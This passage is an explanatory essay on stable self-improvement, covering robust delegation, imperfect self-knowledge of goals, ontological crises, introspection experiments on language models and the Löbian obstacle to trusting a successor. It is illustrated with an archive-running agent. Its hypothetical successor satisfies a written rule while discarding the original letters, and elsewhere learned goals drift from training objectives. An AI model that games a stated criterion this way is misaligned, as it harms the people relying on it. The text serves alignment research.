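# Stable self-improvement when an agent cannot fully state its own goals

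## The claim and its terms

Stable self-improvement means becoming more capable while continuing to pursue the same goals. How an agent could do this is a question in the theory of rational agency, and many of the people who work on it came to it through artificial intelligence. A program that can rewrite itself, or write a better program, may produce something far more capable than its makers, so it matters a great deal what the later program pursues. In *Robust Delegation* (November 2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that the problem is harder than it looks, because an agent runs into trouble if it cannot write out exactly what it wants. They repeated the argument, with small changes of wording, in a longer paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019, revised 2020).

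### An agent that runs an archive

Suppose an agent runs a public archive and wants worthwhile records to stay usable. It can write down part of this goal: keep three copies of every record in different buildings, check the copies for damage each year, and convert files out of formats that current software no longer opens. But it cannot fully state what makes a record worthwhile. It once accepted a box of grocers' receipts because they showed what one street ate during a strike, and it would accept a box like that again, but it has no rule that selects those receipts and rejects the other ten thousand boxes. It also cannot fully state what makes a record usable, since a typed copy of a letter may be all one reader needs but useless to another who is studying the handwriting.

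Records now arrive faster than the agent can judge them, so it considers improving itself. It could rewrite the part of its program that judges new material, or it could build a separate system and give it control. A self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, parameters, memory or hardware. The agent that makes the change is the predecessor, and the agent that exists afterward is the successor, whether it is a modified version of the predecessor or a separately built system. Demski uses the same terms in the project description *Seeking collaborators* and adds that people usually picture the two as one agent at different times.

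The archive agent's true objective is what it actually pursues, or would endorse pursuing, whether or not it can say so. This objective includes its judgement about the receipts. Its stated objective is the description of its goals that it can write down and test or prove things about. That description consists of the rules on copies, damage and formats, plus any rules about worth it manages to add. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the archive agent had one it could consult, it could look up whether losing the parish registers is worse than losing the sound recordings. It has a view on many such questions when it meets them, but it has no table of values that it could write out.

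A guarantee is a proof, or evidence close to proof, that a successor meets a written criterion in every situation the guarantee covers. An agent might get a guarantee that its successor will keep three copies of everything, but it can't get one that the successor will keep what is worthwhile until somebody writes down what "worthwhile" means.

### No sharp line between a successor and a later self

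These definitions treat a modified self and a separate new machine as the same sort of thing. The justification comes from what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change him, so he never has to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic. The theoretical model of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of these environments can contain it. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material,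 so she can reason about her own parts and alter them.

Alexei has a clear boundary between himself and whatever he builds in the game. The archive agent is in Emmy's position, because its program sits on disks in the same building as the records. Next year's version of that program and a new machine are both physical arrangements that this year's actions help to bring about, so in either case the agent has to ask what the result will do once it exists. Humans find this similarity hard to feel. In a comment under the 2018 post, Garrabrant suggested that this is because people can change themselves over time far more easily than they can clone themselves and then change the clone. He did not think the difference was fundamental.

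Formal models bear him out, at least on the structure of the problem. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) includes a model in which each choice has two components, an ordinary action and the policy by which the agent will choose from then on (a policy being a rule that takes the agent's history so far and returns its next choice). An agent that leaves itself alone then follows a policy π of the form

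π(history) = (action, π),

which selects itself again at every step. Staying the same turns out to be one choice of successor among others. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, get a similar result by cutting the agent up. They start from agent-moments, each an agent at the instant of a single decision, and treat an agent-over-time as a collection of these that someone has grouped under one identity. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, it would not prefer to. That definition applies equally well when the two moments belong to different agents. And a logician's treatment, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), finds the same issues in a machine that hands decisions to a second agent and in a machine that edits its own source code. In both cases the first agent has to affirm in advance every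 judgement that the second might make, which is much more than approving one action at a time.

The distinction between self-modification and building a successor still matters for some purposes. A separately built system can run beside its predecessor for a year while the predecessor checks its work, but an agent that overwrites itself loses that option unless it keeps a backup. Demski and Garrabrant also grant that the problem of getting values into the new system is more direct for an agent that builds another agent. The claim is therefore best read as being about what the agent has to establish, and some kinds of successor may still be easier to check than others.

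### The principal-agent problem in three forms

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another to act for it, and the other may have different aims. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* draws the parallel with AI, where people want a system to try to do what they want, and mentions that economists have a measure of the principal's losses from failure, called agency rents. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version in which an agent must get a much more intelligent successor to serve its goals, which they call robust delegation. The predecessor decides exactly what the successor will be like, which no employer can do with an employee, but once the successor exists, its greater intelligence gives it the advantage.

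They describe three forms of it. In the AI alignment problem, a human tries to build an AI system that will reliably help with the human's goals, as the town did when it commissioned the archive agent. In the tiling agents problem, an agent wants to be able to trust its future selves with its goals. (A design tiles if agents of that design choose successors that keep its relevant features, as a pattern repeats across a floor.) In a harder version of tiling, which the archive agent now faces, an AI system has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy and helpful. They called this version stable self-improvement in 2018 and "reflective stability of goal systems under self-improvement" in the 2019 paper, but described it the same way.

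After distinguishing these forms, Demski and Garrabrant write that the forms are separate problems only from a dualistic point of view, and that an embedded agent has the single problem of remaining an agent with stable goals while it learns and changes. Demski and colleagues later sorted the field by who has to trust whom, and their list adds a relation missing from the earlier one, an AI system's trust in humans. A system with that trust would be content to let people modify it or shut it down.

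Demski and Garrabrant give royal succession as a human example of the problem, and more generally point to organisations that must keep their purpose as their members change. A king can pick the tutors, leave a testament and bind the heir with oaths. The heir will still face wars and famines that the testament does not mention, and will have to decide what the old king would have wanted and whether to care about it. The agent's problem is harder than the king's in that heirs are seldom much cleverer than their parents, but easier in that a king cannot design his heir.

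### Two difficulties

Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem to two sources, one of which is imperfect self-knowledge. An agent, human or artificial, may not fully understand itself and its goals. The claim at issue, from MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (the text version of the 2018 post), is that an agent that "can't write out what it wants in exact detail" will find it hard to guarantee that its successor will robustly help with the goal.

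The other is the successor's autonomy. The archive agent wants a successor that will learn things it does not know and use skills it does not have, so it cannot work out beforehand what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a traveller who plans a driving route through a strange city but trusts a later self to work out each step. Relying on a mind to pursue one's goals without predicting its actions in detail is called Vingean reflection. In announcing the report *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, MIRI described it as one part of keeping agents that can improve themselves far beyond human intelligence aligned with human interests.

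The two difficulties are separate, but imperfect self-knowledge would matter much less if the successor were not autonomous. If the archive agent could foresee and judge everything the successor would do, it could approve or reject each planned decision about each box of receipts, without writing its goal down. It needs a written statement because it will not be able to review those decisions. Even a perfect statement would not remove the problem of autonomy, since the agent would still have to establish that a mind it cannot predict will act on the statement.

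Demski and Garrabrant add that, besides the risk of a malicious successor, "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious. The successor also has the problem of respecting the goals of an agent that it can see is inconsistent, in situations that agent could not have understood.

### The argument in steps

Demski and Garrabrant state the claim about self-knowledge in one sentence and do not give its premises. The argument below is a reconstruction, and they might put it differently.

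1. Whatever the agent can write down as its goal differs somewhere from its true objective.
2. A guarantee about a successor holds only relative to a written criterion.
3. A more capable successor will reach cases where the written criterion and the true objective differ, and where the difference matters.

So the agent cannot guarantee that its successor will robustly pursue the true objective.

U is the agent's true objective, and V is the best statement of it that the agent can produce. A guarantee has the form "in every situation in the set S, the successor's choice satisfies V". If a choice in one of those situations would satisfy V but violate U, the guarantee does not rule it out.

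In the archive, suppose V requires that every record survive in three undamaged copies, in a format that current software opens. The agent builds a successor and proves that it will always satisfy V. The successor turns out to be able to transcribe any handwriting without error, which its predecessor could not do. It turns every letter and diary into plain text, stores three copies of each, and discards the scans and the originals to make room. This satisfies every condition in V, but readers can no longer study the handwriting. The predecessor had no rule against this because the question never arose with its own abilities.

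The argument works only if the difference in premise (1) is that the written objective V permits something the true objective U forbids. A written rule against discarding or altering anything would also differ from U, under which it doesn't matter whether a good deal of junk is kept, but a successor that obeyed the rule would destroy no worthwhile record. One could fairly ask whether an agent could rely on statements that err only on the strict side and still benefit from having a successor, since an archive that may never discard anything fills up.

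Premises (1) and (2) already imply that no guarantee covers the whole of the true objective. Premise (3) makes this matter in practice, because a gap that no successor ever reached would be harmless. The word "robustly" in the conclusion depends on premise (3). *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* records that MIRI researchers considered the same kind of case when they asked for agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. Premise (3) is also related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.

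The numbered conclusion is stronger than the original claim. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that a guarantee would be "hard" in 2018 and "difficult" in 2019, and neither word means impossible. The "cannot" comes from reading "guarantee" strictly and from the "whatever" in premise (1), so a reader who accepts only that most statements of a goal fall short should accept only the weaker version, that a guarantee is difficult. Even the strong version is not a prediction about how the successor will behave. The archive agent's successor might preserve the right records for a thousand years, even though its predecessor had no proof of this when it handed over.

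Existing theory has not dealt with this problem either. In *Seeking collaborators*, Demski discusses a line of tiling research on agents that cannot finish every computation, and he guesses that it mainly addresses AI systems whose values are "entirely pinned down", which the archive agent's values are not.

### Two ways out

One response is to refer to the goal without spelling it out. The archive agent could tell its successor to keep whatever the predecessor would have kept, copy over the part of its program that does the appraising without reading it, or have the successor watch it work and infer what it values. A short phrase can pick out an objective that no description of any length captures, much as "the contents of that box" picks out things the speaker could not list. Demski and Garrabrant look for a reference of this kind, which they call a stable pointer to value. It would refer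 indirectly to what the predecessor values without giving the successor a reason to tamper with the place where those values are stored.

The alternative is to do without a guarantee. Sharvesh and Levinstein ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify handing decisions to an AI system. They weigh, under uncertainty, how far the system's values depart from those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and what acts it has available. Demski has moved some way in this direction. He writes in *Seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in proving logically that every action satisfies some safety condition, and that he now prefers probabilistic results about the whole system. He still wants theorems, though, with assumptions as reasonable as he can make them and a check on what happens when those assumptions are not quite true.

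## Ways an agent can fail to state its goals

Premise (1) is that any goal an agent can write down differs somewhere from its true objective. For people, Demski and Garrabrant treat this as close to obvious ("We don't know what we want") and do not go into the reasons, of which there are at least four. An agent may have a goal it cannot inspect. It may judge every case correctly as it arises, but need an impossibly long rule to say how. It may write its goal down exactly, but in terms of a picture of the world that later proves wrong. Or it may have no single consistent goal to write down. One agent can have several of these problems, but the evidence for each varies a good deal, as does the meaning of premise (1).

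### A goal the agent cannot inspect

Suppose the town trained the archive agent's appraising program by scoring it on how often readers later asked for the records it kept. That score is the training objective. Most readers in this town are tracing their ancestors, so the program may have come to favour anything with a list of names in it. This would be its learned goal, and it is stored across millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a rule. When someone asks the agent what its goal is, it answers that it preserves records of historical importance, because it learned to talk from text in which archivists describe their work that way.

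The score, the learned goal and the report all agree on parish registers, but they disagree on last year's telephone directory. Readers seldom ask for it and it has little historical importance, but the program keeps it because it is full of names. They also disagree on a box of unlabelled photographs of the strike. Few readers request it and it contains no names, so the program throws it out, although by the agent's own account it should stay. Demski and Garrabrant give a simpler example of the gap between a training objective and a learned goal. A search for systems that produce pizza may find one that enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Training selects this system because those activities led to pizza in the cases that came up.

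Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained language models on example choices that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking risk, and found that the models could then describe the tendency with some accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted this method to more detailed goals. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one sort of decision (Macbeth chooses condos, Thor chooses refrigerators), and gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 on five attributes, such as floor area or ceiling height. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the existing models further on a narrow set of examples, in this case 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. Afterwards the researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, and separately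 asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

The models' learned weights correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the learned preferences were close to the training objective but not identical to it. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 and .50. For the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, which rules out guessing from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to .74 and .75. This training also improved reports of preferences that no one had deliberately instilled. For new characters, accuracy rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini.

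These results are respectable, but the reports are far from exact. A correlation of .54 means that the reported weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the real ones, and even .75 leaves over 40 per cent unaccounted for. People may not do much better. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of between the weights people report and those behind their choices is about .80, found by Morris and colleagues (2025), and other studies of people have found lower ones. The goals are also very simple, with five numbers each. And it isn't clear that a model choosing on Macbeth's behalf is reporting a goal of its own.

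Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same set-up on the open Qwen3 models and found that during training, the models' reports of their goals lagged behind the goals themselves. They compared the intended weights, the weights behind each model's choices and the weights it reported. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no one had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

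Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network, which processes text through a sequence of layers. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences, but only one reported them accurately. In the accurate reporters, the parameters that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. They guess that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. When they took a 40-layer model that reported badly and restricted training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports improved markedly. This is a very literal case of a goal that steers an agent's choices but that the agent cannot access. The improvement also suggests that the lack of access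 need not be permanent. However, the measure distinguishes groups of models better than single ones, and Atkinson and colleagues allow that a model might report accurately by some unconnected route, which would make it a correct confabulator.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which researchers train an add-on module that gets fine-tuned versions of a model to answer questions about how their behaviour has changed. Even a perfect answer would describe only how a version differs from the original model, so it would leave out any leanings the original already had.

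Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the sceptical case in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing, but repeat that group's own caution that the models may be retrieving a stored fact about themselves without monitoring anything. A stored fact would be enough for writing a goal down if it were true, but it can go out of date when the goal changes. The early Qwen3 model gives some support to this worry, because its choices changed before its reports did.

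Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can detect tampering. They added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether anything had been done to it. Two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected the change fairly often and raised few false alarms. But they also reported tampering when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When the researchers let the models choose between the two explanations, Llama performed near chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Such a system can apparently detect something unusual without identifying it, and an agent needs to know more than that to write out its goal.

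Models do better at the related task of predicting their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, found that models trained to do this predicted themselves more accurately than other models trained on the same data could predict them, and adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. But an agent could predict its own behaviour perfectly and still not know what its goals are.

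### One behaviour, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were considering an AI system that infers what a human wants, but the result applies equally to an agent that studies its own record. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then has to split the policy into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each choice in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

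Suppose the archive agent keeps every box of letters and discards every box of trade catalogues. Let R be the goal of having letters and no catalogues, and let −R be the same goal with every sign reversed.

| Box | Choice | Value under R | Value under −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Keep | +1 | −1 |
| Letters | Discard | −1 | +1 |
| Catalogues | Keep | −1 | +1 |
| Catalogues | Discard | +1 | −1 |

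A rational planner p picks the choice with the highest value. Given the goal R, it keeps the letters and discards the catalogues. A perverse planner, −p, always picks the choice with the lowest value, so given the goal −R, it also keeps the letters and discards the catalogues. In general −p(−R) = p(R), so every act that fits an agent who loves letters and chooses well also fits one who hates letters and chooses as badly as possible. Other pairs of planner and goal fit too. The agent might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or it might want only to do whatever it in fact does in each situation.

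One would like to throw out the perverse planner as a far-fetched hypothesis and keep the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not do this. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Anyone who has a program for (p, R) can get one for (−p, −R) by adding a short instruction to reverse both, and can reverse both again to get back. The two complexities therefore differ by no more than a small constant c:

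|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

An account in which the agent wants nothing is within a constant of the simplest account in complexity. Given the simplest pair that fits the agent's behavior, a short program can compute the policy π and return it as a fixed routine with a reward of zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any account a human would find reasonable is more complex, since it has to record which of the agent's acts were mistakes. If so, a preference for simplicity counts against the reasonable accounts.

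Serving the wrong reward function could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about a helper that does not know which reward function it should serve. Whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some candidate reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

This conclusion has limits. The constant c is small only in programming languages where steps like reversing a sign take few symbols, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable accounts are more complex without proving it. They also note that people constantly infer one another's goals and often agree, which they explain by shared assumptions about near-rational behaviour that people did not get from observation. An agent could make such assumptions about itself, and a successor that learned its goal from behaviour would need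 some too, but the resulting statement would be only as good as the assumptions. The theorem also allows only behaviour as evidence. An agent that could read its own code might find a table of values and a routine that picks the largest, and could work out from these which signs are correct. The archive agent's appraiser has no such table because it is a trained network.

### A goal too long to write

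An agent may be unable to write down its goal even if it can instantly and correctly judge whether the contents of any box it is shown are worthwhile. If the verdict could depend on any combination of 40 yes-or-no features of the box, a full table of verdicts would have 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. At one verdict a second, the agent would need nearly 35,000 years to fill it in.

Real judgement has patterns, so a rule can describe it more briefly than a list of every verdict. The description also never needs to be longer than the agent's program and memory, which produce all its verdicts and so describe exactly how it judges. But an agent must be able to test a stated objective or prove things about it, and it could hardly do either with a printout of parameters that nobody can interpret.

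If the agent is less perfect, the printout would also include its mistakes. If it accepts more boxes on quiet mornings, any rule that predicts its verdicts has to take quiet mornings into account, though they are presumably not part of its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. To find out what these people really wanted, one would need to know not only that they had this bias but how large it was for each person and each product. It seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skill, which feels easy to people who have it but is very hard to express as an algorithm.

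This is a good reason to expect an accurate statement of a human goal to be long, but nobody has produced one and measured its length. A short statement might still come close, and premise (3) concerns how much the remaining difference would matter.

### A goal written for the wrong world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents that have written their goals down successfully and then change their minds about what the world contains. An agent might want to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to nothing in its new world model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a world model recognises.

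His proposed remedy is a translation. Let U be a utility function on the states of the old model. The agent looks for a mapping φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one or, where the match is uncertain, to several old states with probabilities attached. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

new value of s = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

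De Blanc chooses φ using the idea that two good models of the same reality should be able to simulate each other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts an action's effect with the old model, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. A program searches for the φ and approximate inverse that minimize the total mismatch.

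De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end square to its old counterpart, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. As one would hope, the translated goal gives the right-hand square a value of 1 and all the others 0.

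The answer is harder to accept if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which is not one of de Blanc's cases. The same mapping gives the fourth of the five squares a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if it cared about being one step from the right-hand end, but if it cared about being two steps from the left, it should have gone to the middle. These were the same square in the old corridor, and the agent's goal, though stated exactly, doesn't specify which one it meant. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and as impractical for large models.

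*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a harder case, in which the goal is to have as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. This definition is very concrete. But if the agent's world model is a computer program, learned because it predicts well, the agent still has to find the atoms in that program, and the program may be simulating a physics in which atoms are not basic. The paper lists this as an open technical problem called ontology identification.

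Some goals can survive major scientific advances. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the things humans value seem to exist only in high-level models of the world, which contain objects such as tables and chairs, so people can keep their values even when their physics changes completely. They also ask what happens when the high-level model changes. The archive agent's rule about three copies would survive a revolution in physics. The rule would be harder to apply if the agent learned that the deeds it receives from the land registry had never been fixed documents, and that a constantly changing database generates a new one for each request.

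In cases like these, the stated objective may have matched the true one in every situation the agent could describe when it wrote the statement. Premise (1) is then true only if "differs" includes failing to cover, or being ambiguous about, situations the agent could not describe.

### No single goal to state

The archive agent might prefer saving the parish registers to saving the sound recordings, the sound recordings to the photographs, and the photographs to the parish registers. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(registers) > U(recordings) > U(photographs) > U(registers), and no number is greater than itself. Any consistent ranking that the agent writes down contradicts at least one of its preferences.

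An agent can find out which preference it would give up by thinking harder if reflection always leads to the same answer, but in people it may not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky (1974) on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles on which many people's answers conflict with standard expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and when the experimenters argued for one side, some participants changed their minds and contradicted what they had said before. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research showing that people's judgements of their own values depended on something as trivial as the order of the questions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine trying to help a toddler achieve its goals and noticing that the right questions could make it seem to want almost anything.

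Language models show signs of something similar. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) uses matched items to compare the values that four models express in multiple-choice answers with those they show when carrying out tasks as agents, and reports strikingly different profiles. The models may have a consistent goal that governs their actions but report it poorly in multiple-choice answers. Or they may have different leanings in different settings and no goal that covers both. The comparison does not show which explanation is right. Better introspection would help an agent write down its goal only if the first explanation is correct.

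An agent with cyclic preferences could adopt a ranking and stick to it, but it would then be choosing a goal, whereas premise (1) is about describing one. The premise also assumes that the agent has a true objective from which its statement could differ. For this agent, the premise must be weakened to say that any consistent statement of its goal conflicts with something it pursues. There may then be no complete answer to whether a successor has kept the goal, however well the agent understands itself.

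### Agents whose goals are already written down

Some programs seem to be clear counterexamples to premise (1). A chess program can contain an exact definition of checkmate and search for moves that lead to it. The stock example in discussions of AI is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, with the rule for counting them written in its code. If a program's choices maximise a short explicit function, that function is its true objective, and the program can state it by printing a few lines. Its makers may regret choosing that function because their own goal is different, but premise (1) concerns only the program's goal.

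Premise (1) is therefore false as a claim about all agents. Demski and Garrabrant did not make that claim, since their sentence begins with "if". But the premise applies to more agents than the examples suggest. An agent is an exception only if its explicit function drives its choices and the function's terms stay meaningful as the agent learns. In a trained system, the explicit function is usually the training objective, which may have produced a different learned goal. "Checkmate" stays meaningful because the rules of chess are the program's whole world, and the program will not discover that they are something else. "Diamond" and "paper clip" may not, because a machine acting in the physical world will keep revising its idea of what that world contains. So the premise still covers agents that acquired their goals by learning, including people, and many agents with explicit goals about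 an outside world that they do not yet fully understand.

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal concerns only its own inputs. AIXI, for example, maximises the reward signal it receives, and the range of signals it could receive stays the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. If the town rebuilt the archive agent to care only about the reading on a gauge in the reading room, the agent could state its goal completely, but the records would matter to it only as far as they affected the gauge's reading.

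## What a guarantee about a successor consists of

Premise (2) is that a guarantee about a successor holds only relative to a written criterion. It applies even to an agent that can state its goal perfectly, such as the archive agent rebuilt to care only about a gauge, because that agent still has to use the statement to prove something about its successor. The proof also needs assumptions. In *Abram Demski*, a description of his research for the training programme MATS, Demski writes that nobody can prove absolute safety from no assumptions, so researchers have to track what they assume and connect it rigorously into an argument. For a successor, most of the assumptions describe its program, hardware and surroundings. The goal has to appear in the conclusion, which is that the successor will achieve the goal.

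### Where the goal enters the proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The search works from a list of axioms, which describe:

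- how the hardware moves from one state to the next
- the machine's own program as it stands at the start
- the environment, with probabilities where the designer is unsure of it
- the utility function u, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The machine looks for a theorem of one particular form:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(carry on as before).

Carrying on includes searching for other rewrites, so the machine has a reason to reject a small improvement if it can expect a much better one soon. It stays unchanged until it finds a proof of the inequality, then switches.

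The last axiom supplies the goal by defining u. Without it, the machine could still prove that a new program would run faster or use less memory, but it couldn't prove that either was an improvement, because u would be undefined. The machine may rewrite u, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile by the existing u, so it protects whatever function its designer put in the axioms. Suppose the archive agent had this design and its utility function counted the records that satisfied its written rules V. A rewrite that turned letters into plain text and discarded the originals would make room for more records, so the agent might well produce a valid proof that this was an improvement.

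Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used a simpler rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a written goal G and reasons in a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action b only if it has a proof in T of

b → G,

or in words, "if I do b, the goal is achieved". Building a successor is one more action, so before building one the agent has to prove that doing so achieves G. It doesn't have to compare the successor with every alternative, as the Gödel machine does, but it needs G on the right of the arrow.

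The archive agent could write "worthwhile records survive" in place of G, but what it could then prove would depend on how it treated the word "worthwhile". If it added the word to T without defining it, no proof would reach a conclusion containing the word. If it also added a few axioms, for instance that the grocers' receipts from the strike are worthwhile, it could prove that a successor would keep those receipts, and anything else that followed from the axioms, but nothing about next week's boxes unless an axiom covered them. It could instead define "worthwhile" as whatever its present appraising program would accept. Premise (2) allows this because it requires the agent to write down something that settles what counts as success, and the agent might do that by pointing to a program it doesn't understand.

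### Trusting choices that nobody has made yet

Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a successor whose actions an agent can't foresee. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't foresee in detail what a much greater intelligence would do. Demski and colleagues take the Vingean Principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The principle requires that a result about trust allow for a predecessor that doesn't know what its successor will do, and that the predecessor base its trust on the successor's general properties.

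Classical decision theory excludes such a case. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An omniscient agent that knew its successor would choose rationally could work out the best policy and so know every choice in advance. Researchers at MIRI later developed reflective oracles, which give probabilistic agents a consistent way to reason about themselves. In *Seeking collaborators*, Demski describes them as allowing a kind of prophecy, since a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Trusting a successor is easy under those conditions, but our universe doesn't seem to permit computers of this kind.

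Without prophecy, the agent needs a statement that covers every action its successor might take:

for every action b, if the successor does b, then G is achieved.

A chess player can be confident that a strong program will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves, but only if the player knows what counts as winning. Similarly, the less an agent can foresee of its successor's behaviour, the more its confidence depends on its criterion for success.

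### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to self-trust

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 reveals a flaw in the obvious way to prove the general statement, which is to build a successor that follows the same rule as its predecessor. The argument is that if the successor acts only on proofs that its actions achieve G, and its proofs are reliable, then whatever it does will achieve G.

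Write □P for "the system T can prove P". The statement □P → P then means that if T can prove P, P is true. Anyone who trusts T would presumably accept that for every P. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. In symbols,

□(□P → P) → □P.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system (of the usual strength) cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and we add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, because if T did, P would be true. But T does not prove P exactly when adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T can prove P.

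For an agent that wants to trust a successor like itself, this is a serious problem:

1. The agent acts only on proofs in T of statements of the form b → G, and its successor will follow the same rule using the same T.
2. The agent therefore knows that if the successor does b, T can prove b → G.
3. To conclude that the successor will achieve the goal, it needs to get from "T can prove b → G" to b → G. It doesn't know which b the successor will choose, so it needs this step for all of them.
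4. By Löb's theorem, T supports the step for a given b only if T can already prove b → G for that b.

So the agent can approve its successor in this way only if T proves that every action open to the successor achieves the goal. If one of those actions is burning down the archive, T would have to prove that this achieves the goal, and the agent's proofs would be worthless. Demski and Garrabrant state the general result that agents who trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent.

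The agent has no such trouble with a proof it can read. If the successor showed it a proof that moving the parish registers to the upper floor would achieve G, the agent could check each line and accept it. The trouble arises only with proofs the successor hasn't found yet, and finding those proofs is why the agent wants a more capable successor.

One way around the problem is to give the predecessor a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that everything T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can't trust a copy of itself, so its own successor must reason in a weaker system. An agent that began with ten such layers would run out after ten generations, each able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed this loss of strength, which is undesirable in self-improvement.

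### Putting a task off for ever

An agent might instead trust its later selves without proof that they are trustworthy. Suppose the archive agent needs a studio to copy a cracked wax cylinder. Any day will do, and the cylinder won't get worse. The agent may wait on a given day if it can show that the copying will happen eventually. It also assumes, without proof, that its later selves will act only in ways that achieve the goal.

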